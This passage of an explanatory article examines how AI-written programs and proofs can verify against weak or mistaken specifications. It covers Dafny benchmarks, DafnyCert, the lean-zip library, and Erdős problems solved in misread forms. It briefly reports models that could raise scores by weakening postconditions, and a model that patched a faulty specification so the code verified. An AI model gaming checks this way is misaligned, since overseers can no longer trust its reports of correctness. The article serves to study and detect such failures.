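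Vempaty and colleagues fault the use of the verification rate to summarize this pipeline, which was not designed to produce the kind of proof they were looking for. That is fair to the published prompt, although Li and colleagues open their paper with an example that has a full postcondition. Li and colleagues also relied on other evidence, since their chatbot describes its specification in ordinary language and the user corrects the description until the user accepts it.

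In one demonstration, the researchers asked for a sequence in which each term is the sum of the previous three, but deliberately included a typo. The mistyped rule added the terms one, two and four places back, which left the term for n = 3 undefined. The model appears to have repaired the specification by giving that term a fixed value, and the program then verified. The definition was now consistent but produced the wrong sequence, with 3 instead of 4 for n = 5. The model's summary mentioned the added value, and the researchers pointed out the typo in reply.

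Most of the programs in the reproduction worked despite their empty proofs. On HumanEval, 1,519 passed the benchmark's tests, but only 1,270 passed an extended set. At least 355 of the 1,625 verified programs (22%) therefore failed a test in the extended set, and the 99.1% verification rate does not reflect these failures. Programs with a postcondition passed the tests less often than those without one, by 14 percentage points on HumanEval, though this may only mean that the model wrote postconditions for harder tasks.

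### Proofs that do refer to the specification

Vempaty and colleagues also built their own pipeline, VCG, which divides the work among seven AI agents. It accepts a component as verified only if a postcondition refers to the specification file. They added this rule after an internal audit in which about 27% of verified components failed it.

When the specification exists before the agent starts, a stricter rule can forbid the agent to change it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models to write programs for given specifications. A model could have earned a better score by weakening a postcondition or excluding difficult inputs, so their software compares the specification in each submission with the original and penalizes any change. This check does not improve a specification that was bad from the start.

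All 18,008 components that VCG verified passed the second check, but some fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. The failures were 124 of 1,080 programs (11.48%) on a version of MBPP for the programming language Rust, and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) on Rust problems from LeetCode, a website for programming puzzles. Weak specifications are an obvious explanation, but Vempaty and colleagues note that the fault could also lie in the translation from Dafny to Rust, the software that runs the tests, or the tests themselves. The totals don't show which cause is most common.

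The other 1,316 LeetCode programs passed their hidden tests. For each problem these programs solve, *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) provides an expert-reviewed specification and a method for comparing a new specification with it. Only 535 of the 1,316 programs (40.7%) had specifications that passed this comparison.

That figure probably makes the specifications look worse than they were. The comparison requires a precondition to allow exactly the same inputs as the experts' version, including limits such as a maximum list length of 100,000. A proof that also covers longer lists would fail this comparison, although it guarantees more. Missing limits may well be common. For *AuXSpec* (2026), two experts reviewed 100 specifications that were written by specially trained models and accepted by an automatic evaluation. They found ten errors, all in preconditions.

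Writing the proofs for such problems is no longer the hard part. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, the best model at proofs, GPT-5.5, succeeded on only 13.82% of the problems at the first attempt. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems needed for the benchmark in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Opus 5.5 could revise its proofs and worked in Lean. It was also given the specifications, and GPT-5.5 had scored 57.16% on the separate task of writing them.

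### Testing a specification with wrong answers

If someone knows the right output for a few inputs, software can test a specification before any program exists. It replaces each right output with wrong ones, called mutated outputs, and checks whether the specification rejects them. In 2024, Lahiri applied this method to a specification that GPT-4 had written for finding the elements two lists have in common. The specification had two conditions:

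- Every number in the result occurs in both lists.
- No number occurs twice in the result.

The dataset's labelers had marked this specification as strong. For the lists [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the expected result is [4,5]. The specification rejects [6], because 6 is not in the second list, but it accepts [4] or [5] alone. It rejected 60% of the mutated outputs. Lahiri later pointed out that even the empty list satisfies it, since it has no number that could break either condition.

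The correction changes "every number in the result occurs in both lists" to "a number is in the result if and only if it occurs in both lists".

| Result for [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10] | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [4,5] | Accepts | Accepts |
| [5,4] | Accepts | Accepts |
| [4] | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects |
| [6] | Rejects | Rejects |

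Xie and colleagues used mutated outputs on a much larger scale. They turned postconditions into programs that accept or reject an answer, then ran these on a median of 2,610 wrong answers per problem. The method exposed 60 incomplete postconditions in a benchmark of 1,006 problems, although human experts had already reviewed the specifications. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or -1 for both if the number is absent. The specification accepted [-9,-8] because it did not require each position to be either -1 or non-negative.

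About 15% of the postconditions could not be turned into programs, often because they made claims about infinitely many values, and people had to review those by hand. The method also catches a weak specification only if the tests include a wrong answer that the specification accepts. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a model had to specify a task that pairs up numbers with no common divisor greater than 1. Its specification required only that the numbers in a pair not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6. If the only wrong answer tested had been the pair 2 and 4, this specification would have looked sound and complete.

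### Testing a specification with wrong programs

Testing a specification by changing the program instead of its output requires no known answers. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) presents a tool that makes small changes to a verified Dafny program and runs the verifier again. If a changed program, or mutant, still verifies, the specification may be weak. In the paper's version of the common-elements program, deleting the block that adds numbers to the result leaves a program that always returns an empty list but still verifies.

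Real systems can have weak specifications too. Silva and colleagues cite IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose code removed duplicate requests so that each request took effect exactly once. The specification did not require this, so the system still verified after researchers disabled the removal of duplicates with a small patch.

A surviving mutant only suggests that a specification is weak, because some mutations don't change what the program does. Adding 0 to a number, for example, changes the code but not the result. Amaral and colleagues examined 284 surviving mutants by hand and found five weak specifications. Much of the work is in this examination, because someone has to determine whether each mutant behaves differently and whether the difference matters.

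Silva and colleagues automate the first of those decisions with their tool DafnyCert, which runs the original program and the surviving mutants on the same inputs. If two programs verify against the same specification but return different outputs for a permitted input, the specification must allow both outputs. DafnyCert saves the two programs and the input as a certificate of weakness. Anyone can recheck the certificate without trusting the search that found it.

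One program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. Its specification, labeled "strong" in the benchmark, requires only that the answer be at least 0. For a ladder with one rung at a height of 463 and a maximum step of 1, the program returns 462, but DafnyCert found that a program that always returns 0 also verifies.

### Proving that only one output is possible

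Failing to find a second program doesn't prove that none exists. To certify a specification as strong, DafnyCert generates code that calls the same function twice with the same input, then uses Dafny to try to prove that the results are equal. Dafny analyzes these calls using only the function's specification, not its code, so it can complete the proof only if the specification allows no more than one output for a given input.

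The maximum function shows why this works. Let y₁ and y₂ be two results that satisfy the correct definition of `MaxCorrect`. No number in the list is larger than y₁, and y₂ is in the list, so y₁ is at least y₂. By the same reasoning, y₂ is at least y₁, so they are equal. If `MaxCorrect` only requires a result of at least 0, y₁ could be 0 and y₂ could be 7, so the proof fails.

The proof would also succeed if the precondition were impossible to meet. Suppose it requires a list of at least two numbers, in strictly increasing order, whose first and last numbers are equal. No such list exists, so Dafny can prove anything about the results, including that the results are equal. DafnyCert guards against this by having Dafny try to prove a statement that is always false. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other and DafnyCert rejects the certificate. Otherwise the assumptions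 are probably consistent, though Dafny may have missed a contradiction.

Silva and colleagues ran DafnyCert on 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks, and it certified 91.3% automatically. They completed four of the remaining certificates by hand, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 completed the other 336 for about $90. The same validation software checked all the certificates.

| | Strong | Weak | Total |
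|---|---|---|---|
| Certified automatically | 515 | 3,055 | 3,570 |
| Certified by hand or by the agent | 72 | 268 | 340 |
| Total | 587 | 3,323 | 3,910 |

These results don't mean that 85% of specifications in ordinary use are weak, because most of the methods came from VeriEquivBench, for which a language model wrote both a "strong" and a "weak" specification for each problem. Those labels were unreliable. Among single-method files, DafnyCert's certificates showed that 252 of the 359 specifications labeled "strong" (70.2%) were weak. In the other benchmark, people assigned the labels, and the certificates contradicted 20 of them. Of those 20, 19 were also "strong" labels on weak specifications.

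The certificates also show that surviving mutants can mislead unless their outputs are compared with the original program's. Of the 72 strong specifications that DafnyCert could not certify automatically, 61 had at least one surviving mutant that behaved exactly like the original program. Anyone who treated every survivor as a sign of weakness would have wrongly judged those 61 specifications to be weak.

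### Freedom that the owner may want

The corrected common-elements specification is still weak by Silva and colleagues' definition, because it allows both [4,5] and [5,4]. Lahiri considers both acceptable, and therefore objects to requiring a single output and prefers to measure how many wrong outputs a specification rejects. But someone still has to decide which outputs are wrong, because a tool that counted [5,4] as wrong would score the specification lower for allowing an output its owner wanted to allow.

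Some of DafnyCert's certificates appear to concern specifications that leave the order of a list open. Silva and colleagues added nine kinds of mutation to those in MutDafny. In the benchmark with human labels, their search found evidence for 50 weak specifications, eight of them only because of the added mutations. In almost all of those eight cases, the mutation that exposed the weakness changes the order of a list. The certificates prove that the specifications leave the order open, but they don't prove that this is a fault.

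A strong specification can also require the wrong behavior. DafnyCert certified one specification as strong although people had labeled it weak. The specification allowed exactly one output for each input, but not the one the task described, so the human label was a better guide to the specification's quality. Searching for a second program could not have revealed the error, because every program that satisfied the specification behaved in the same wrong way.

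In *claimcheck*, Amster (2026) tries to detect such errors by comparing a specification with the written request. One model translates the specification into plain English without seeing the request, and another judges whether the translation matches the request. This could catch a strong specification for the wrong task, but the judge can be mistaken, and the request itself may be ambiguous, like "remove duplicates".

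Certificates of weakness could still make the owner's work easier. To find the weakness by reading the ladder specification, the owner has to notice what it omits. The certificate shows one ladder with two answers, 462 and 0, so the owner only has to decide whether both are acceptable. TiCoder generates similar questions, but it cannot generate any when all its candidate programs share a mistake. DafnyCert deliberately alters a program, so it can produce an alternative that no model proposed. Silva and colleagues did not test how accurately people answer such questions. A strong specification gives the owner no pair of answers to compare, so an owner who suspects that it requires the wrong thing has to read it or try it on examples.

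## A verified compression library and the faults found in it

Most of the verified programs in those benchmarks are short exercises. Lean-zip is closer to software that people depend on. It is a Lean version of zlib, a C compression library that many other programs use. AI agents wrote it and proved theorems about it in early 2026, in an experiment by Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), reports in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that Claude, a general-purpose model, did the work with minimal human guidance and no special tools for proving theorems.

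The AI first wrote a readable version in Lean, which passed zlib's existing test suite. It then proved theorems about that version's main properties. A faster version, with a proof that it behaves the same as the readable one, was still unfinished in February.

### What the round-trip theorem requires

The main theorem is that, for any data smaller than one gigabyte and at any compression level, compressing the data and then decompressing the result succeeds and returns the original. Compression therefore never loses information on such data, because if two different files had the same compressed form, the decompressor could not return both.

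However, two functions that return their input unchanged also satisfy the theorem. So do several other pairs that a user of zlib would not want:

| Compressor | Decompressor | Round trip works | Compatible with zlib | Saves space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns its input unchanged | Returns its input unchanged | Yes | No | No |
| Compresses well, in a format of its own | Reads only that format | Yes | No | Usually |
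| Copies the data uncompressed into a valid zlib file | Reads any zlib file | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compresses well, in the zlib format | Reads any zlib file | Yes | Yes | Usually |

Compatibility and reduced size therefore need separate evidence. No theorem could guarantee that the library shrinks every input, because there are 2^n strings of n bits and only 2^n − 1 shorter ones. If every n-bit input shrank, at least two would share an output, and the round trip would fail for one of them. A theorem could limit how much a file grows, but how much space the library usually saves has to be measured on real files.

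The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, not files from other programs or damaged or malicious ones. De Moura argues that proving exposes wrong assumptions that code and tests share, because those assumptions lead to statements that nobody can prove. But if the AI had misread the zlib format in the same way for compression and decompression, the round trip would still work and the theorem could still be proved. Zlib's own tests are more likely to reveal such a mistake.

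The AI chose the one-gigabyte limit. De Moura explains that it bounds the "fuel" in the proof, a counter that guarantees a function eventually stops, and that a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. Zlib has no such limit, so the precondition excluded inputs that the program should handle. By June, slides from Lean (2026) presented a new version in which the caller passes a maximum output size to the decompressor, and the round trip now holds for any data no larger than that maximum.

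Such a maximum protects against small files that expand until they fill the machine's memory. But the new theorem covers only data within the maximum, so a decompressor could ignore the maximum and still satisfy the theorem.

### What the project proved, tested and left out

Zlib, gzip and most ZIP files compress data with DEFLATE and add their own headers and checksums. De Moura's announcement lists round-trip theorems for zlib, gzip and DEFLATE on its own. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 blog post on kirancodes.me, reports that the proofs also cover Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes, and the CRC-32 checksum.

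| Part or property | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Round trips for DEFLATE, zlib and gzip | Theorems |
| Huffman coding and CRC-32 | Theorems |
| Same behavior as zlib | Zlib's test suite |
| Faster version matches the readable one | Proof unfinished in February 2026 |
| Reduction in size | No theorem in the announcement |
| ZIP archive parser | No theorems |
| Bindings to the C libraries | Outside the Lean proofs |

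A user would have had to put this list together from several places. The project's README, *lean-zip* by kim-em (Morrison's GitHub name), lists no theorems. It describes the package mainly as bindings that let Lean programs call the C versions of zlib and Zstandard, a newer format. Its examples use `Zlib.compress` and `Zlib.decompress`, which appear to be those bindings, but the main theorem is about `ZlibEncode.compress` and `ZlibDecode.decompressSingle`. Someone who copied the examples would probably be running C code that the theorem does not cover.

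The README lists some limitations. Programs that decompress data piece by piece have to limit the total output themselves. Another user of the same machine could also redirect a file to a different folder while lean-zip is extracting an archive, and Lean's standard library has no way to prevent this.

A proof of compatibility first requires a formal specification of the format. Senjak (2018) wrote one for DEFLATE in Coq, another language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Senjak could only test whether the specification matched the English standard, using a well-known collection of files. *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard*, by a programmer who wrote a decompressor from the standard alone, describes some cases the standard leaves open. In those cases, a compatible program has to do whatever existing programs do.

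Even much more detailed theorems can leave compatibility to tests. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a Zstandard decompressor in Lean, inspired by lean-zip. Part of it builds a table of states, where each state stands for a symbol and determines which states can come next. Language models took about 20 minutes to prove four properties of every table it builds:

- The table has the right size.
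- Each symbol has the right number of states.
- Every step leads to a state in the table.
- For each symbol that can occur and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

These properties don't determine the order of the table's entries. If two entries with different symbols were swapped, all four properties would still hold, but the program would misread files from other programs. The Zstandard standard includes three sample tables, which ImperialViolet checks with ordinary unit tests.

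### The fuzzing experiment

The blogger at kirancodes.me had Claude test lean-zip by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs and watching for crashes. The blogger first removed the theorems, documentation and C bindings so that Claude would not give up early on code it knew to be verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on compression, decompression and the extraction of ZIP and tar archives, using tools that detect memory errors. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modeled on known zlib vulnerabilities.

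In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found a crash in the ZIP archive parser and a memory fault in Lean itself, but no memory fault in lean-zip's own code.

Lean-zip's parser reads the expected data size from the archive and requests that much memory without comparing it with the size of the file. A tiny file that lists an enormous data size can therefore crash the program. The standard unzip program checks the listed size first. No theorems had been proved about lean-zip's parser, although the post describes the code under test as "purely the verified code".

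The memory fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses for tasks such as reserving memory. When a program requested an amount of memory close to the largest number the machine can represent, the runtime's calculation overflowed to a very small number. The runtime then reserved too little memory, and the program could write past the end of it. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had this fault.

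A false size in a ZIP file could trigger either fault. If the parser had never requested more data than the file contained, a property someone could have stated and proved, it would not have crashed or passed the oversized request to the runtime.

Lean's developers fixed the runtime quickly. According to the release notes for version 4.29.1, dated April 14, the oversized request now causes an out-of-memory error (Lean, 2026). New checks also turn similar overflows into crashes, which are less dangerous than corrupted memory. Version 4.28.1 received the same fix that day (Lean, 2026). The fix did not change lean-zip's parser, so a false size can still stop the program unless the parser checks it.

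The 106 million runs are good evidence that lean-zip's code is memory-safe, but weak evidence that the theorems are the reason. Lean prevents most memory errors by design, even in code without theorems, and the archive parser had no memory fault of its own. Claude also credited Lean's type system when it assessed the code. The post reports no comparison between lean-zip's output and zlib's, so the experiment gives little evidence about compatibility.

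### Whether the proof had failed

Some readers objected to the post's title because nothing Lean had proved turned out to be false. One fault was in code that no theorem covered and the other in the runtime, and fixing them does not change the round-trip theorem. Neither fault was in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports a separate fault in the kernel, which Lean's developers fixed in July.

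The objection is right about the theorem, but people who use a compression library run the whole program. The theorem describes mathematical functions, which never run out of memory. The compiled program behaves like those functions only if the compiler, the runtime and the machine all carry them out correctly. Short summaries of the project can easily omit this. Lean's slides from June, two months after the experiment, still said that the AI had "proved the code correct".

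The post also overstates the theorem when it calls decompression "exactly the inverse of compression". Different compression levels can turn the same data into different files, all of which should decompress to that data. Compressing the data again at one level can't recreate them all.

The blogger's conclusion is more careful than the post's title. The blogger calls the lack of memory faults in the application code the remarkable result, says both faults lie outside what the proofs cover, and argues that verification depends on which questions people ask and which foundations they trust. The archive parser was a poor part to leave without theorems because it is the first code to handle a stranger's ZIP file. Still, it was reasonable to start with compression, where the algorithms are complicated, and most programmers trust their language's runtime.

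Kirancodes.me compares the result with an older one for CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the programs it produces behave as their source code requires. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested CompCert with Csmith, which generates random C programs to find compiler bugs. They found bugs in the unverified front end, which processes the source code first, but none in the verified optimization stages.

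CompCert's result is stronger evidence for verification than lean-zip's. Csmith looks for compiled programs that give wrong results, the kind of error CompCert's proof is meant to exclude. The fuzzers in the lean-zip experiment looked for crashes and memory errors, so they hardly tested what the round-trip theorem guarantees.

### What a reviewer needed to read

Lean checks the proofs in lean-zip, but a reviewer still has to read the theorem statements, find the parts that have no theorems and identify what the proofs assume. The main theorem covers the round trip of compressing data and then decompressing it. It is four lines long, much shorter than the compression and decompression code, so the proof saves a lot of reading on that point. But the theorem would also hold for functions that return their input unchanged, so the reviewer has to look elsewhere for evidence of compatibility and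 smaller files.

Software could list every function that no theorem mentions. The archive parser would have been on that list, but a person would have had to recognize that it mattered more than a function that prints a help message. The list would also miss functions with the wrong theorems. The decompressor has a theorem that mentions the maximum output size, but a reviewer has to read it closely to see that it doesn't require the decompressor to respect that maximum.

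The trusted base is harder to review. Few people would read a programming language's memory code before accepting a compression library. Knowing that lean-zip relied on that code would not have revealed the fault, but it could have led someone to test the runtime, which took Claude less than a day. The owner would also have known that programs using lean-zip needed rebuilding after Lean released the fix, even though the theorem and its proof had not changed.

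## Formal proofs of a different problem from the one intended

The theorems about lean-zip cover only part of a program that people run as a whole. In pure mathematics there is usually no program beyond the theorem, so once Lean accepts a proof, the main question left is whether the theorem is the one people wanted. This can be hard to answer for an old conjecture, because the mathematician who posed it may have stated it differently in different places and may no longer be alive to ask.

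### Erdős problem 124

Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects and numbers on a website. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave a Lean version of problem 124 to Aristotle, a theorem prover from the AI company Harmonic. Within hours, Aristotle produced a proof that Lean accepted.

The problem starts with several different whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1, as they do for 3, 4 and 7 (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1). The powers of all the bases go into one list. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from this list, with no entry used twice.

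Erdős published two versions, which differ in where the powers start.

| | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Powers of each base d | 1, d, d², … | dᵏ, dᵏ⁺¹, … for any fixed k of at least 1 |
| Extra condition | None | No number above 1 divides all the bases |
| List for 3, 4 and 7 | 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, … | 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, … (with k = 1) |
| Where it appears | Two problem collections by Erdős, 1997 | A paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, 1996 |

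The easier version follows from Brown's criterion, a known result about lists in ascending order that start with 1. If each later entry is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it, every positive whole number is a sum of entries. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the three 1s give every number up to 3. Adding 3 extends this to 6, adding 4 extends it to 10, and adding 7 extends it to 17.

The same holds for any permitted bases. Let m be an entry greater than 1. For each base d, the powers of d smaller than m add up to at least (m − 1)/(d − 1). Because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, all the entries smaller than m add up to at least m − 1, as the criterion requires.

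This argument fails without the 1s. For the bases 3, 4 and 7 with k = 1, no sum gives 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 or 15, and the question is whether there are always only finitely many such gaps. The extra condition also becomes necessary, because if all the bases were even, every entry would be even and no sum could be odd.

Nguyễn (2025) opened a thread about the proof, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, on a forum for Lean users. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the statement was right before anyone got excited. Bloom answered the same day that the proof was correct and Erdős had asked the question, but that it was the easier of two versions. Bloom added that the proof appeared not to apply to the harder version in the 1996 paper, and Alexeev agreed with this assessment.

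Aristotle had proved the problem as literally stated in the 1997 collections. Bloom thought Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and misstated it, but called this pure speculation. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which Bloom took as weak evidence that its four authors had overlooked it. If so, Erdős may have meant the easier question. The 1996 paper is the best guide to his intent, but it isn't conclusive.

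The Lean statement came from an open collection of problem statements maintained by Google DeepMind. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about that collection, reports that the statement also included an unintended extra hypothesis. An extra hypothesis can weaken a theorem, but Aristotle's proof did not use this one. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now states both versions of the problem in Lean and credits only the easier one to Alexeev and Aristotle.

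### Seven hundred problems answered in ordinary language

AI systems can also answer the wrong question without using Lean. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a week in December 2025 when Google DeepMind ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked as open on Bloom's website. Aletheia wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical language, and its built-in verifier, which also worked in ordinary language, discarded those that seemed wrong.

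| | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that Aletheia's verifier considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Solutions that people could definitely mark correct or incorrect | 200 |
| Technically correct solutions | 63 |
| Solutions that answered the intended question | 13 |

Mathematicians, most not specialists in the relevant area, first narrowed the 212 solutions to 27. A smaller group of specialists then examined those closely and consulted outside experts. Since 63 of the 212 solutions were technically correct, the first group excluded at least 36 technically correct solutions. The non-specialists may have been able to see that many of these missed the point of the question.

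Only about one in five of the technically correct solutions answered the question Erdős meant. A proof checker could have exposed the errors in the 137 flawed solutions, but it would not have rejected the 50 that correctly solved a different problem. It could also have settled a dispute over Aletheia's original proof for problem 1051. Four mathematicians accepted the proof, a fifth considered one step too loose, and they still disagreed after discussing it.

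Some of the 50 misreadings came from mistakes on the website or in Erdős's own papers, but most came from ambiguous terms and notation, such as "completeness", which can have a strong or a weak sense. Bloom's website explains which conventions it uses, but nobody had given Aletheia that explanation. The one in five figure therefore partly reflects missing context, and a better prompt might have improved it considerably.

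Formal verification can't detect a misread problem by itself, but it can help, contrary to what Feng and colleagues write. Writing a problem in Lean forces someone to choose between its possible meanings, and a reader can then see the choice. According to *Formal Conjectures*, attempts to write problem 978 in Lean showed that the original question needed several more hypotheses, and the website's wording changed as a result.

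The longest and hardest part of the DeepMind project was checking whether each solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. During these checks, the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four. The project's 13 successes were these four and another nine that were already in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include results of literature searches and not all 700 problems were really open.

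### The missing condition in problem 75

The flaw in problem 124 was fairly easy to spot because the solution followed directly from a known result. The flaw in problem 75, which Feng and colleagues discuss in an appendix, was harder to spot. The problem is about graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. Its chromatic number is the smallest number of colors needed to color the vertices so that no two joined vertices share a color. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them.

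The website asked whether some graph has both of these properties:

- Its chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest infinity larger than the number of whole numbers.
- For every ε > 0, every sufficiently large finite part of it, with n vertices, contains an independent set of more than n¹⁻ᵋ vertices.

Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. It gives a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any part with n vertices needs at most log₂(log₂ n) + 3 colors. For example, a part with 65,536 vertices needs at most seven colors, so at least 9,363 of its vertices must share a color, and those form an independent set. For any ε > 0, the guaranteed size of this set exceeds n¹⁻ᵋ once n is large enough.

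The solution is correct and the problem is not trivial. But the team learned from outside experts that the intended problem also requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ vertices. The website had copied its question accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős omitted this condition. He stated the problem correctly in a 1982 paper with two coauthors and in another paper from 1995.

The omission matters. Another DeepMind model solved a stronger form of the problem, in which every finite part has an independent set containing at least a quarter of its vertices. The team repaired the proof, which works if one assumes the continuum hypothesis, a standard extra assumption about infinite sets. But its graph has 2 to the power ℵ₁ vertices, more than the intended question allows. Checking the website against its source would not have revealed the error, because the source was wrong too. To catch the error,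 someone had to know the other papers or recognize that the question was odd.

### Theorems that the prover wrote itself

Alexeev gave Aristotle a theorem to prove. When Aristotle also has to write the theorem, it can misstate even a problem whose meaning is clear. In *From 67% to 97%*, the GitHub user igorrivin (2026) tested it on 823 problems from George Pólya and Gábor Szegő's *Problems and Theorems in Analysis*. Aristotle produced a complete, checked proof for 97.6% of the problems, but only 67.3% of its formal statements were correct.

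These percentages correspond to about 803 proofs and 554 correct statements. Even if Aristotle proved every correct statement, about 249 of its proofs were of statements that did not match the problem.

One problem is to prove that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can weigh any whole number of units in exactly one way, if weights may go in both pans of the scale. To weigh an object of 5 units, for example, the 9 goes in one pan and the 3 and 1 join the object in the other. Aristotle proved that there is always a way to do this, but its theorem left out the claim that there is only one.

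In two other examples, Aristotle proved supporting results but never stated the main theorem. One of the problems was to find the number of solutions to an equation, and the Lean code broke off partway through. A missing theorem is easier to notice than a missing claim of uniqueness. The 67.3% therefore includes some unfinished work as well as theorems that subtly differ from the intended problem.

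The write-up links to a repository of evaluations but doesn't explain whether people or a model judged the statements' correctness, how they did it, or how reliable the judgments were. It also promotes igorrivin's own system, which scored 97.4% on the same measure. GPT-5.4 scored 85.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 50.8%, so the results depend heavily on which system writes the theorem. The examples show that Aristotle sometimes proves less than intended, but how often this happens is much less certain.

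### Statements that people write and review

One safeguard is to have people write the formal statement before an AI system tries to prove it. Contributors wrote the early statements in DeepMind's collection by hand. Most contributors now use AI tools, but someone who knows both Lean and the subject must still review each submission. The collection has 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open conjectures, and contributors have fixed 291 that did not express the intended problem.

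| Where the error arose | Statements fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Lean | 252 (86.6%) | A definition of polynomials with odd coefficients that no polynomial satisfied |
| Something the source left unstated | 23 (7.9%) | A question that only concerned sufficiently large numbers |
| The source itself | 16 (5.5%) | A paper that required a quantity to equal a value instead of being at most that value |

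The polynomial example shows how a detail of Lean can break a reasonable definition. All the coefficients of x² + 3x + 1 are odd. But Lean also gives this polynomial a coefficient of 0 for x³ and every higher power, and 0 is even. The definition required every coefficient to be odd, so no polynomial satisfied it.

Errors in the source, like those in problems 75 and 124, make up a small share of the fixes, but they may be more common than that suggests because they are the hardest for a Lean expert without specialist knowledge to fix. Problem 728 also had an error in its source, and the website's community had to agree on what the problem should have been before anyone could say that AI had solved it. The mathematician Terence Tao describes the AI solution as being "in the spirit of the problem" as the community reconstructed it.

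Contributors also test their definitions by proving simple facts about them. These supporting statements make up more than a third of the collection. DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the other statements, and people who inspect its successes mostly find misstated problems. If a famous conjecture has a three-line proof, something is probably wrong with the statement. An easy proof is a less useful warning sign when the altered problem is still difficult, as problem 75 was.

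Some errors still get through. DeepMind audited 100 statements from a benchmark based on the collection and found 14 that did not match their sources, a count it treats as a minimum. Seven of the 14 were valid problems at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and three made the claim weaker. Few of the errors would therefore have let an AI system succeed too easily. Errors are likely to be fewer when the subject is simple. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses conjectures about integer sequences partly because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, while other conjectures depend on long chains of definitions.

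Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, did much of the judging before any proof was attempted. They took 50 of their benchmark's 68 conjecture statements from DeepMind's collection and had AI write the other 18, each of which Bloom reviewed. When an Erdős problem could mean several things, Bloom chose the interpretation that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest. The same choice can then apply to every model that attempts the problem.

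Unless someone decides which version of a problem was intended, a proof may leave people unsure whether the problem is solved. Problem 741 asks about the "density" of a set, a term with several definitions. An earlier DeepMind agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, but the version for lower density remained open.

### Translating a theorem back into English

Reviewing thousands of statements by hand is slow, so researchers also have models do some of the checking. Amster's *claimcheck* checks program specifications by translating them back into plain English, a method called back-translation. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, use the same method for mathematics, as part of a project to write a standard reference work on mathematical functions in Lean.

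The translating model receives the theorem and all its definitions, but not the programmers' comments, which might describe what the theorem was meant to state. A judging model then compares the translation with the reference work and with a list of conditions that apply throughout a chapter. Because the translating model never receives the reference work, it can't gloss over a discrepancy to make the two match.

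Back-translation can confirm that the wording matches without revealing that the hypotheses contradict each other. One theorem concerned the Fresnel integral C(z), a function of complex numbers that equals zero at infinitely many points x + iy with x and y both positive. The reference work lists these zeros by increasing absolute value (distance from 0) and gives approximate formulas for x and y far along the list.

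The AI-written theorem made two assumptions about the list:

- It contains every zero for which x and y are positive.
- The real part, x, strictly increases from each zero to the next.

According to the formulas, zeros x + iy far along the list have a large x and a y close to 0. The function also has a mirror symmetry, so if x + iy is a zero, y + ix is one too. Some zeros must therefore have real parts arbitrarily close to 0. The zeros can't all be listed in order of increasing real part, because the list would have to begin with the smallest real part and there isn't one.

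No list can meet both assumptions, so the theorem is vacuous. The judging model still rated the theorem's back-translation faithful. Lean accepted the proof, and none of the other methods Mei and Douglas compared flagged the statement.

The theorem would still be wrong if "real part" were replaced with "absolute value". A zero and its mirror image are the same distance from 0, so a list that contains both can't be in strictly increasing order of absolute value either. The theorem would also have to exclude the mirror images, because the formulas fit only the zeros near the horizontal axis. The passage that Mei and Douglas quote from the reference work doesn't mention this.

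### Testing for contradictions and false claims

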